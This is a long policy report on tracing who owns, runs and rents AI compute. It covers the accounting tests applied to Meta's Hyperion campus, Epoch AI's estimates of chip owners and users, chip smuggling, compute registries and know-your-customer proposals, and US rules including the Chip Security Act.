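The Wall Street Journal called this aggressive accounting in November 2025. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron's Footsteps?* (2026), the Journal's article noted that the treatment assumes Meta lacks control, although Meta is the party with expertise in running data centers. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a bond-market trade publication, argued that keeping the debt off Meta's books is hard to reconcile with the risk bond investors thought they were taking.

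Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for the hardest and riskiest judgments in an audit. Auditors rarely issue such a warning about a single prominent deal at a major client, according to a Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Hills's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* quotes EY as calling the matter "especially challenging" because of the judgment needed to decide which activities most affect the venture's performance.

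Meta's argument has some merit because rent for the first four years covers less than half of the campus's cost, so investors depend heavily on what happens afterwards. But the venture needs a new tenant only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to renew. If Meta stays for the full 20 years, the remarketing decisions may hardly matter until then.

The dispute is about debt and has little bearing on who will use Hyperion. Meta will occupy the campus whether or not it consolidates the venture, and under the lease test it will control the use of the buildings despite the funds' 80% stake. Meta disclosed its stake, its leases and its maximum loss in the notes to its accounts. A researcher can learn more about the campus from those notes than from the ownership percentages.

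### Which party each test names

The same differences appear in the shed example. In the table below, the register, banking and variable-interest columns cover control of Chipco, and the lease column covers control of its chips.

| Party | Company register | Banking test | Lease test | Variable-interest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord and power supplier | No | No | No | No |
| Investment fund and the firm that manages it | The firm's founder, if one person controls it | Yes, the fund has all the votes | No, Chipco has leased the chips out | Probably, if it decides what happens to the chips after the lease |
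| Lenders | No | No, they have no votes | No | Exposure, but no power before a default |
| Operator | No | Probably not from the lease alone | Yes, under its lease from Chipco | Possibly, if it also has a cheap option to buy the chips |
| Cloud tenant | No | No | Yes, if its contract is for these chips in particular | No |
| AI developer | No | No | Yes, if the cloud tenant can't realistically move it to other chips | No |

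The developer chooses all the jobs, but only the lease test can identify the developer. The other tests identify the fund or its managers, who may not know the developer exists. Those tests give the right answer for an official who wants to know who could sell Chipco to a foreign buyer.

The operator's position is the least certain. If it could buy the chips cheaply at the end of the lease, it would gain most from any rise in their value and would in effect decide where they went next. An accountant might then conclude that it controlled Chipco. That would also change the result under banking law, which presumes control when one company consolidates another.

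At Hyperion, a register's ownership entry does not identify Meta, while the banking test would probably identify both Meta and the funds. The lease test identifies only Meta, but Meta reads the variable-interest test as excluding itself.

### Subleases and resale

Three parties have a "yes" in the lease column because a customer can rent out what it has rented, which is called a sublease, while the original lease stays in force. Chipco leases the chips to the operator, the operator may sublease them to the cloud tenant, and the cloud tenant may sublease them to the developer. Subleasing counts as an economic benefit, so the operator still has a lease even if it subleases all the capacity.

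Counting the same 50,000 chips once for every party with a lease would give a total of 150,000. A researcher could avoid this by following the chain of contracts from Chipco and assigning the chips to the last party with a lease. If the cloud tenant subleased racks with 30,000 identified chips to the developer and sold time on the other 20,000 by the hour, the researcher would assign 30,000 chips to the developer and 20,000 to the cloud tenant.

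The cloud tenant's contract with the developer matters most here, and outsiders are unlikely to see it. If it only requires the tenant to supply computing of a certain quality, the tenant can move the developer to another site, and the trace stops at the tenant. A substitution clause could therefore change which of the two companies the trace identifies as controlling the whole cluster.

Some buyers commit to buy capacity they may never use. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the amount can fall if the cloud company sells that capacity to other customers. Meta's commitment may have helped the cloud company build the capacity, yet other companies could end up using all of it. A list based on signed contracts might count the full amount as Meta's.

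### Contract length and default

A lease under IFRS 16 can be short. In one of its worked examples, a customer hires a truck for a single week-long trip. A developer that rented an identified cluster for a week would likewise control it for that week. Customers can leave leases of 12 months or less off their balance sheets, so a company could control a large cluster for most of a year without its accounts showing the asset.

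Accounts can understate how long a customer will control a data center, because they include an optional renewal period only if the customer is reasonably certain to use it. Meta's accounts could show four years of control over the Hyperion campus even if Meta renewed every lease and stayed for 20. At the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion over the 20 years, five times its initial commitment.

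The rules on early exit are less suitable for compute. If both sides can leave without a significant penalty, the lease is treated as lasting only until either could leave. If Anthropic's contract for capacity at Colossus is a lease, this rule might apply once either company can give 90 days' notice. An accountant would also consider whether leaving would be costly in practice, for example because one side had spent heavily on the site.

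If only the supplier can end the contract early, accountants count the full term, because the customer has to keep paying for as long as the supplier wants. This is a sensible way to measure what the customer owes, but not how secure its access to compute is. A developer could be recorded as controlling a cluster for five years even though the supplier could end the contract next month.

A default can suddenly change who controls the chips. Suppose the developer stops paying the cloud tenant, so the tenant can't pay the operator, the operator misses its rent to Chipco, and Chipco fails to pay its lenders. The lenders can then take the chips and sell them. Before the default, the lenders don't count as controllers under any of the tests. Afterwards, they may have the most important decision left, which is who gets the 50,000 chips.

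Lenders also have influence before anything goes wrong. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) explains that every part of these deals has to be financeable from the outset, including the contracts with chipmakers and the leases to users. A lender could therefore insist on a creditworthy tenant, or on a lease that would bind a new owner of the chips, which could let the same jobs keep running after a sale. A record of who controls a cluster would be more useful if it listed such rights separately, with the event that triggers each one.

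### Can companies design around the tests?

The main objection to borrowing these tests is that they exist to inform investors, and companies structure deals to get the accounting they want. Meta has an obvious incentive to avoid consolidating Hyperion, which would add billions of dollars of debt to its balance sheet. A former accounting official quoted in Weaver's *Complex VIE Guidance Offers an Escape Clause for Private Companies* says that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, found a way within the earlier rules to keep debt off its books despite fully guaranteeing the financing, and that the variable-interest rules were a response.

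The lease test has weak points too. Deloitte has seen companies argue that a contract isn't a lease because the supplier keeps some intangible benefit, such as data about how a customer uses the equipment. Cloud companies collect a lot of usage data, so they could make the same argument. A company could also rent 89% of a shared pool to stay below the usual 90% line. Weaver notes that private companies have alternatives to the variable-interest rules, and many AI developers and neoclouds are private.

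A regulator can still use the conditions for a lease without relying on the company's accounts. It could read the contracts itself, ignore usage data and set a threshold below 90%. It would also have some protection against sham clauses, because a right to substitute chips counts only if the supplier could really use it and would gain by doing so. To avoid having a lease, a developer would have to let its supplier move it between chips, and would therefore lose some control. By contrast, someone with 26% of a company can sell two percentage points to drop below a 25% ownership threshold and lose almost no influence.

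This reply is weaker for the variable-interest test, because the result depends heavily on which activity a company picks as the most important. Reasonable readers can reach very different conclusions about Hyperion, even with an auditor checking the work. Part of the problem is that the test concerns a vehicle's economic performance. An agency interested in compute could instead look for the party whose decisions most affect what the chips do. For Hyperion, choosing which jobs the chips run would then matter more than finding a future tenant, which would probably make Meta the controller.

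## What public data show about who holds AI compute

Outsiders rarely see the leases and cloud contracts that determine who uses a cluster, so researchers work out who holds the world's AI compute mostly from sales figures, company accounts and news reports. The most complete public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025.

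### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Epoch AI starts by estimating how many chips each maker sold, using the maker's revenue, average chip prices and any chip counts that companies disclose. It then converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because chips with the same rating can still differ in memory and software.

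The next step is to divide the chips among buyers. This is easy for the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, because Epoch AI credits them to the designer. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign, because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who ends up with them.

Epoch AI estimated who holds AI compute from several kinds of evidence. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI then compared those shares with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered that unlikely, so it raised Meta's share to about 13%.

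CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses more than most. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,470 watts per chip. In 2025 it reported only its power capacity, from which the researchers estimated that it had about 520,000 chips by the end of the year, including some waiting for a data center. The estimate allows for the higher power consumption of newer models. To check it, they calculated that the installed chips would have earned $4.9 billion at ordinary rental prices, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

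Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. It draws a random value from every range, calculates the holdings, and repeats this thousands of times. The published figure is the median result, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when their ranking is fairly secure, because some errors would shift both companies' figures in the same direction. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than the researchers think, both figures would rise.

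The ranges don't account for mistakes in the method. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

### The latest shares

Five American companies, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's pages, including *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), with figures Network World reported in *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

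| Owner | Estimated holdings at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million, of which its own chips make up almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million |
| Meta | About 2.3 million |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million |
| CoreWeave | About 850,000 (range 811,000 to 866,000) |
| SpaceX, through xAI | About 550,000 |
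| All Chinese companies, official purchases only | Just over 5% of the world total |

These shares are already old. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that pace continued in 2026, about two thirds of the compute in existence in December 2026 was sold after the period the table covers.

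### What counts as owning

Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It credits rented compute to the cloud company. If outside investors own part of a site through a joint venture or special-purpose vehicle, it may still credit the whole site to the technology company. It does this for Colossus II, which it describes as jointly owned by xAI and outside investors.

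Epoch AI therefore attributes chips held by a financing vehicle to the company that runs them, and traces no further. In the shed example, it would probably credit the operator. Neither Chipco, which has title to all 50,000 chips, nor the developer that uses them would appear.

Epoch AI's rule for counting chips can give a different answer from the lease test. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana held Amazon's own chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Amazon reportedly built the campus for Anthropic, which is probably its only or main user. An accountant might decide that Anthropic leases those chips and controls their use, but Epoch AI counts them as Amazon's.

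Several other things are missing from the data or hard to find in them:

- **Location.** Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show which country the chips are in, and American cloud companies often build abroad.
- **Idle chips.** Makers usually record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.
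- **Smaller owners.** About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately. Dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it.
- **Individual Chinese companies.** The "China" category combines all mainland buyers, and it doesn't mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.
- **Some in-house chips.** Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's.

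The smaller owners matter most for ownership tracing. It is easy to find out who runs Google, but a neocloud that started two years ago with private money might have an obscure owner, or the same owner as three other neoclouds.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggled compute separately because smugglers don't publish accounts. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), it gives two estimates of the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

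One estimate began with indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers assumed that authorities and reporters had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with 25% as the middle guess. They also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and arrived at about 530,000. The other estimate multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

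The blended estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods rely on some of the same news reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. At the central estimate, smuggling would raise the Chinese share of world compute from just over 5% to 8% or 9%. Even at the top of the range, all Chinese companies together would own much less compute than Google.

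### Counting by user instead of by owner

Suppose the world has ten units of compute. Company A owns six, B owns three and C owns one. A fourth company, D, owns none but rents four units from A and two from B.

| | A | B | C | D | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units owned | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Units used | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.42 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one company has all the compute and approaches 0 if very many companies have equal shares. The index is 0.46 by owner (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) and 0.42 by user (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.6²).

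The two totals are close, and the leader has 60% in both rows, but the leader is A in one row and D in the other. An official who looked only at the index might conclude that the attribution rule hardly mattered, and then regulate the wrong company.

Small changes to the example can also change the index a lot. If two rival developers each rented three units instead of D renting all six, the index by user would fall to 0.24, while the index by owner would stay at 0.46. If look-through showed that one person controlled both A and C, the index by owner would rise to 0.58.

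Epoch AI has made both counts for the real world. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading AI developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
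| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI owns very few chips but probably used more compute than any other developer. Epoch AI reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest serves Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and search, advertising and other products.

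The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute. Adding the squared shares of the five largest owners gives a concentration index of about 0.12. The same calculation for the five developers gives between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on how many chips were running. This range understates concentration among users in general because it omits everything that Google and Meta run outside their AI labs. Still, the owners look considerably more concentrated than the developers, which was much less true of A, B, C and D.

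The quality of the evidence varies by developer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gave almost the same figure. The main source for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI gave its investors its estimate of Anthropic's capacity. The estimate for DeepMind has the widest range because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

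"Use" is ambiguous too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Microsoft has long done the same with OpenAI's. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assigns the chips behind these services according to the developers' financial accounts. It counts the chips serving Anthropic's models as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. Chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models are not counted as OpenAI's, since in 2025 OpenAI did not pay for them and booked only a fifth of the revenue.

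The choice could change each developer's total by 10% to 25%. A developer may also be unable to reassign such chips to its own research, no matter who pays for them. If control means choosing which workloads run, some of the compute that Epoch AI credits to Anthropic may instead count as the cloud companies' compute.

### Location, operator and chip maker

Governments often want to know which country has power over a cluster, but its location is only part of the answer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan now have marginal roles in AI supercomputing. It also cautioned that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since many customers connect remotely.

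In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip makers. They studied the infrastructure of nine public cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market.

When an American cloud company owns a data center in Finland that runs on Nvidia chips, Finland can inspect the building and cut off its electricity. The United States can give orders to the company and block the sale of replacement chips. If a Finnish company bought the data center, Finland could give orders to the new owner, but the United States could still block the chip sales.

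A study of public clouds misses clusters that companies build for themselves. Meta, for instance, has no cloud division but is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. A provider's nationality is also only a first step in look-through, because a company with a Finnish address can have a foreign parent.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied operators in more detail and across a wider range of projects. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any data centers, supercomputers or clouds of its own. They followed up by hand, recorded 26 facts about each project and checked every entry against its sources. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a reported value of $360 billion.

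American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects that sources described as AI-related, American companies operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the investment, and those operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11%. Every AI project with available information about its chips used American designs.

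The largest gap is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the investment. The American share of investment would be 48% if Americans ran none of those projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Planned projects often have no announced operator yet, so some of the gap may close over time.

The 48% figure has other weaknesses. Investment is a rough substitute for computing capacity, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Public information on Chinese projects is limited. The team also counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, so a firm that looks after the cooling can be counted as an operator just like one that decides which customers get the chips.

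The team also estimated that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's compute. It took an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%. The 54% comes from a study of the largest cloud companies' data centers, which do much besides AI, so the total is best read as "probably most". Richardson and colleagues point out that legal authority is also weaker than control, because the host country can claim authority over the same site.

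### Records that a tracer could combine

Epoch AI's data show roughly how much compute the big companies own, but not who controls a particular data center. To find that out, an investigator would have to combine records that different agencies keep for other purposes.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Directors and, in some countries, the people in control | Tenants and customers, and nearly all owners of American companies |
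| Securities filings | Leases, guarantees, spending and sometimes chip counts | Private companies, and the names of customers |
| Legal entity identifiers | A permanent code for a company, and its parent in the accounts | Companies without a code, and owners who are people |
| Land and power permits | The site, its size and the company that applied | The chips, and whoever is behind the applicant |
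| Customs data | The importer, the supplier and the value of a shipment | The final user, and many goods that travel by air |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and the pace of construction | The owner and the user |

**Securities filings** are the most detailed source on large listed companies, but they can mislead about where chips go. Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers. About a fifth of its revenue in its last financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, yet Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

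Filings can also describe a company without naming it. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that buys a meaningful amount of computing from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself.

A **legal entity identifier** is a 20-character code that companies obtain mainly to take part in financial markets. Its public record gives the company's name, address and registration number, and any parents that consolidate it in their accounts. The record is therefore very good for tracing ordinary subsidiaries, but much less useful for the joint venture at Hyperion, because Meta doesn't consolidate the venture and so would not have to appear as its parent.

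Developers need permits before they build, and local authorities often publish the applications. An application for backup generators can show how much electricity the developer expects the site to use. But the applicant may be a subsidiary that exists only to hold the land.

Customs data can show who brought chips into a country. Bloomberg, for example, compared the import records of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, with the number of chips at its sites. But access to such data is uneven. The United States makes cargo manifests public for ships but not for aircraft, and AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air. Customs codes also tend to group AI servers with other computers.

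**Satellite images** can show the chillers on a data center's roof, which indicate how much heat the machines inside produce. That can help estimate how much power they use and how many chips there are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, using images and permits. But Epoch AI acknowledges that images can leave it unclear who owns and uses the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers by satellite, but it sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

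### Matching names across records

These sources rarely use the same identifiers for companies. A building permit doesn't normally include the applicant's legal entity identifier, and a satellite image contains no names. Anyone tracing ownership usually has to match records by name and address. Missing a match makes one owner look like several, so ownership seems less concentrated than it is, while wrongly matching separate owners makes it seem more concentrated.

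Comparing large files can produce many false matches. If a tracer compares 1,000 permit applicants with a register of two million companies, there are two billion pairs to check. A computer that wrongly matched only one pair in a million would produce 2,000 false matches. The tracer can remove most of them by also requiring the same registration number, address or director. But a shared address or director helps little when a formation agent has registered thousands of companies at that address or the director is hired to sit on dozens of boards.

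Names in other scripts add to the problem, since two Chinese companies with different names can look identical in Roman letters. Names and owners also change. Colossus belonged to xAI until SpaceX absorbed that company in February 2026, so a tracer needs to record when each name and link began and ended.

Even a correct name may refer to the wrong party. The data center campus in Abilene, Texas, is widely known as Stargate, after a joint venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the land and buildings belong wholly or partly to the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. As far as Epoch AI knows, neither OpenAI nor the Stargate venture owns any of the site. A tracer searching the land records for "Stargate" could find nothing, or could search for "Crusoe" and mistake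 the landlord for the owner of the chips.

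## Proposals for compute registries and customer checks

Much of this matching would be unnecessary if companies had to report who owns, runs and rents each large cluster. Researchers have suggested two main ways to collect that information. A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and when its ownership changes. Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to identify each customer and who owns or controls that customer.

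The most detailed proposals date from 2023 and 2024, when the US government was starting to adopt parts of them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the main executive order behind that effort. The main tracking bill now before Congress deals with where chips are rather than who controls them.

### Registers that follow the chips

Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip. Auditors would compare the register with the physical chips. If a reseller had bought 5,000 chips, reported no sales and could show auditors only 1,000, it would have to explain where the other 4,000 went.

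Each chip would need a permanent identifier, and it is an open question how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is to use tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint. Sastry and colleagues were less worried about factories secretly making unregistered "ghost chips", because advanced chips are hard to make.

The ledger would name Chipco as the buyer of its 50,000 chips. But this design has no rule for finding out who owns Chipco, and it would not record Chipco's lease of the chips to the operator.

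Another design, OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), covers both owners and rentals, at least in outline. An international non-profit would run the register. The manufacturer would record each new chip, and the buyer and seller would both confirm a sale within about a week. The buyer's confirmation matters most, because a smuggler could otherwise invent a sale to explain missing chips. Cloud companies would record rentals, and owners would report chips that were lost, stolen or destroyed.

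One proposal would require companies that buy AI compute through shell companies to declare their true owners, much as British companies declare people with significant control. It doesn't set an ownership percentage or say how to trace a stake through several companies, so it lacks a test for beneficial ownership.

OHGOOD might also use a refundable deposit to encourage accurate entries. The manufacturer would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would receive the money in five yearly instalments. At $40,000 a chip, the deposit on Chipco's chips would be $100 million, and Chipco would receive $20 million a year as long as its entries were correct. This would give Chipco a strong incentive to keep them correct, but the cloud tenant, which owns none of the chips, would have much less incentive to report which developer is using them.

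### Checks on cloud customers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so Sastry and colleagues thought a regulator could learn only a limited amount from a record of who owns chips and where they are. They suggested that cloud companies also identify their customers and report very large users. If a model then caused harm, a regulator would know which company to call to have it shut down.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out such a scheme for the United States:

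1. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already tracks for billing, and converts them into a total number of operations.
2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold.
3. It identifies the customer and its beneficial owners before the customer reaches the threshold, or else cuts off access.
4. It keeps the records itself and reports only customers that match a government list of high-risk features.

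Those features include a place on a US sanctions or export list, close ties to a country of concern, and funding from an unclear source. The records would cover the customer's directors, legal form and stated purpose, and each owner's name, nationality, date of birth and home address. Where relevant, the cloud company would also look into anyone subletting the compute.

Egan and Heim's ownership test, taken from the US company register, covers anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim also hoped the register would help expose shell companies, but it can hardly do that since the exemptions of 2025.

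Egan and Heim suggested a threshold for customer checks near the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. But Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would make the largest runs 8 to 64 times larger in three years. A fixed threshold would soon have covered many more customers, so they wanted the government to review it regularly.

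A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting up its orders, as bank customers did when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. If one person owns two shell companies and each orders 60% of the threshold amount, neither company needs a check, although the owner has ordered 120% in total. To catch this, a cloud company would have to look for common owners among customers whose orders are below the threshold.

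Tracing who controls shell companies is harder if they use different clouds. Competing cloud providers might break antitrust law by sharing customer lists, so Egan and Heim suggested cryptographic methods that let two providers see which customers they have in common and nothing else. These methods work only if a customer appears the same way in both lists, so they would not link two shell companies with different names, even if the same person controls both.

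Banking also shows that such rules can fail without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

#### Measuring what a customer could have trained

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave cloud companies a larger role. They would protect their customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Much of this would not require them to read anyone's code or data. A cloud company can estimate the most that a customer could have computed:

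*operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × fraction of peak speed achieved*

An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the shed's 50,000 chips were H100s and ran for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. US policy at the time required reports on training runs that used more than 10²⁶.

The developer could instead train for 45 days at the shed, then move the half-finished model to another cloud and train it there for 45 more. Each cloud company would count only 0.65 × 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted cloud companies to track the rate of computing as well as the total, since both companies would see a customer using 50,000 chips at once.

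It is harder to tell what a job is for. Researchers have built software that identifies types of AI workload with 95% accuracy from data such as how busy the chips are. But suppose 10 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs were training runs that a regulator wanted to know about. With a 5% error rate, the software would correctly flag 9 or 10 of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues warned that this error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and a customer who wanted to hide a training run could make it higher.

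They also suggested that cloud companies adopt banks' "enhanced due diligence," which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's beneficial owners. They didn't set an ownership threshold for this.

A cloud company is a poor check on a developer that it owns or depends on. Heim and colleagues recommended extra outside scrutiny where the two are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from false reports. Google, Meta and SpaceX all train models on their own clusters, so the recommendation would affect much of the leading research. A regulator would still have to define "close partners". The banking test could help because it considers small stakes together with the business between two companies.

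### What the US government tried

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, included a simple register of computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed, or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to tell the government its location and computing power. The requirement covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second whose machines also had very fast network connections.

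The threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at their faster 8-bit speed. If the shed had H100s, it would have been halfway to the threshold at 16-bit precision and almost exactly at it at 8-bit.

The order had no ownership or control test. Chipco acquired the shed's chips and the operator possesses them, so either or both might have had to report them. The developer that uses the chips probably would not have, but it would have had to report separately on its largest training runs. The government would have learned more from those reports about who was using the chips.

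#### The 2024 cloud rule

The other American attempt was a customer-identification rule for companies that rent out servers. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write one in January 2021, at the end of his first term, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could find out who they were. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

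The proposed rule, set out in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), would have required American cloud companies to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists the minimum information to collect, including names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Cloud companies had told Commerce that their practices before opening an account varied, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

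The proposal's test for a customer's beneficial owners was almost the same as the one used by the US company register, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A beneficial owner had to be an individual, so a state-owned customer might have appeared only under an official's name.

The rule also covered resellers. American resellers had the same duties as cloud companies. A foreign reseller needed its own identification programme, and the American company that supplied it had to send that programme to Commerce within 10 days of a request, according to Arnold & Porter (2024).

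The shed's operator would have had to check the cloud tenant if the tenant was foreign, and the tenant would have had to check a foreign developer. This approach is a good model for tracing use, since each company checks only the customer it deals with. But the rule applied only to foreigners, so if everyone in the chain was American and had American owners, no cloud company would have had to verify who was using the 50,000 chips.

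Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country with many malicious users. Cloud companies with good security programmes could have applied for exemptions. Some commenters on an earlier notice argued that skilled hackers would get past any identity check, and others argued that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds.

#### What became of them

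Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the cluster reports and removed the basis for the cloud rule's reports on AI training. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final cloud rule. The customer checks were also based on the 2021 order, which the revocation didn't affect, so Commerce could probably still revive them.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers have since concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sold abroad to have a way to verify whether they have been taken to a prohibited location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

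The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, unanimously according to Legis1. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Senate was expected to include the bill and two others on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment in its annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November.

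To check where a company's chips are, the Commerce Department could accept the company's statement, require inspections, or use "pings", in which a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location. The response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

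The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but Foster's account still makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe.

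Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that location features would give attackers new ways into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responded to a related worry that pings can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. Inspections would avoid adding anything to the chips, but Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, so a company might know when to hide chips or bring them back.

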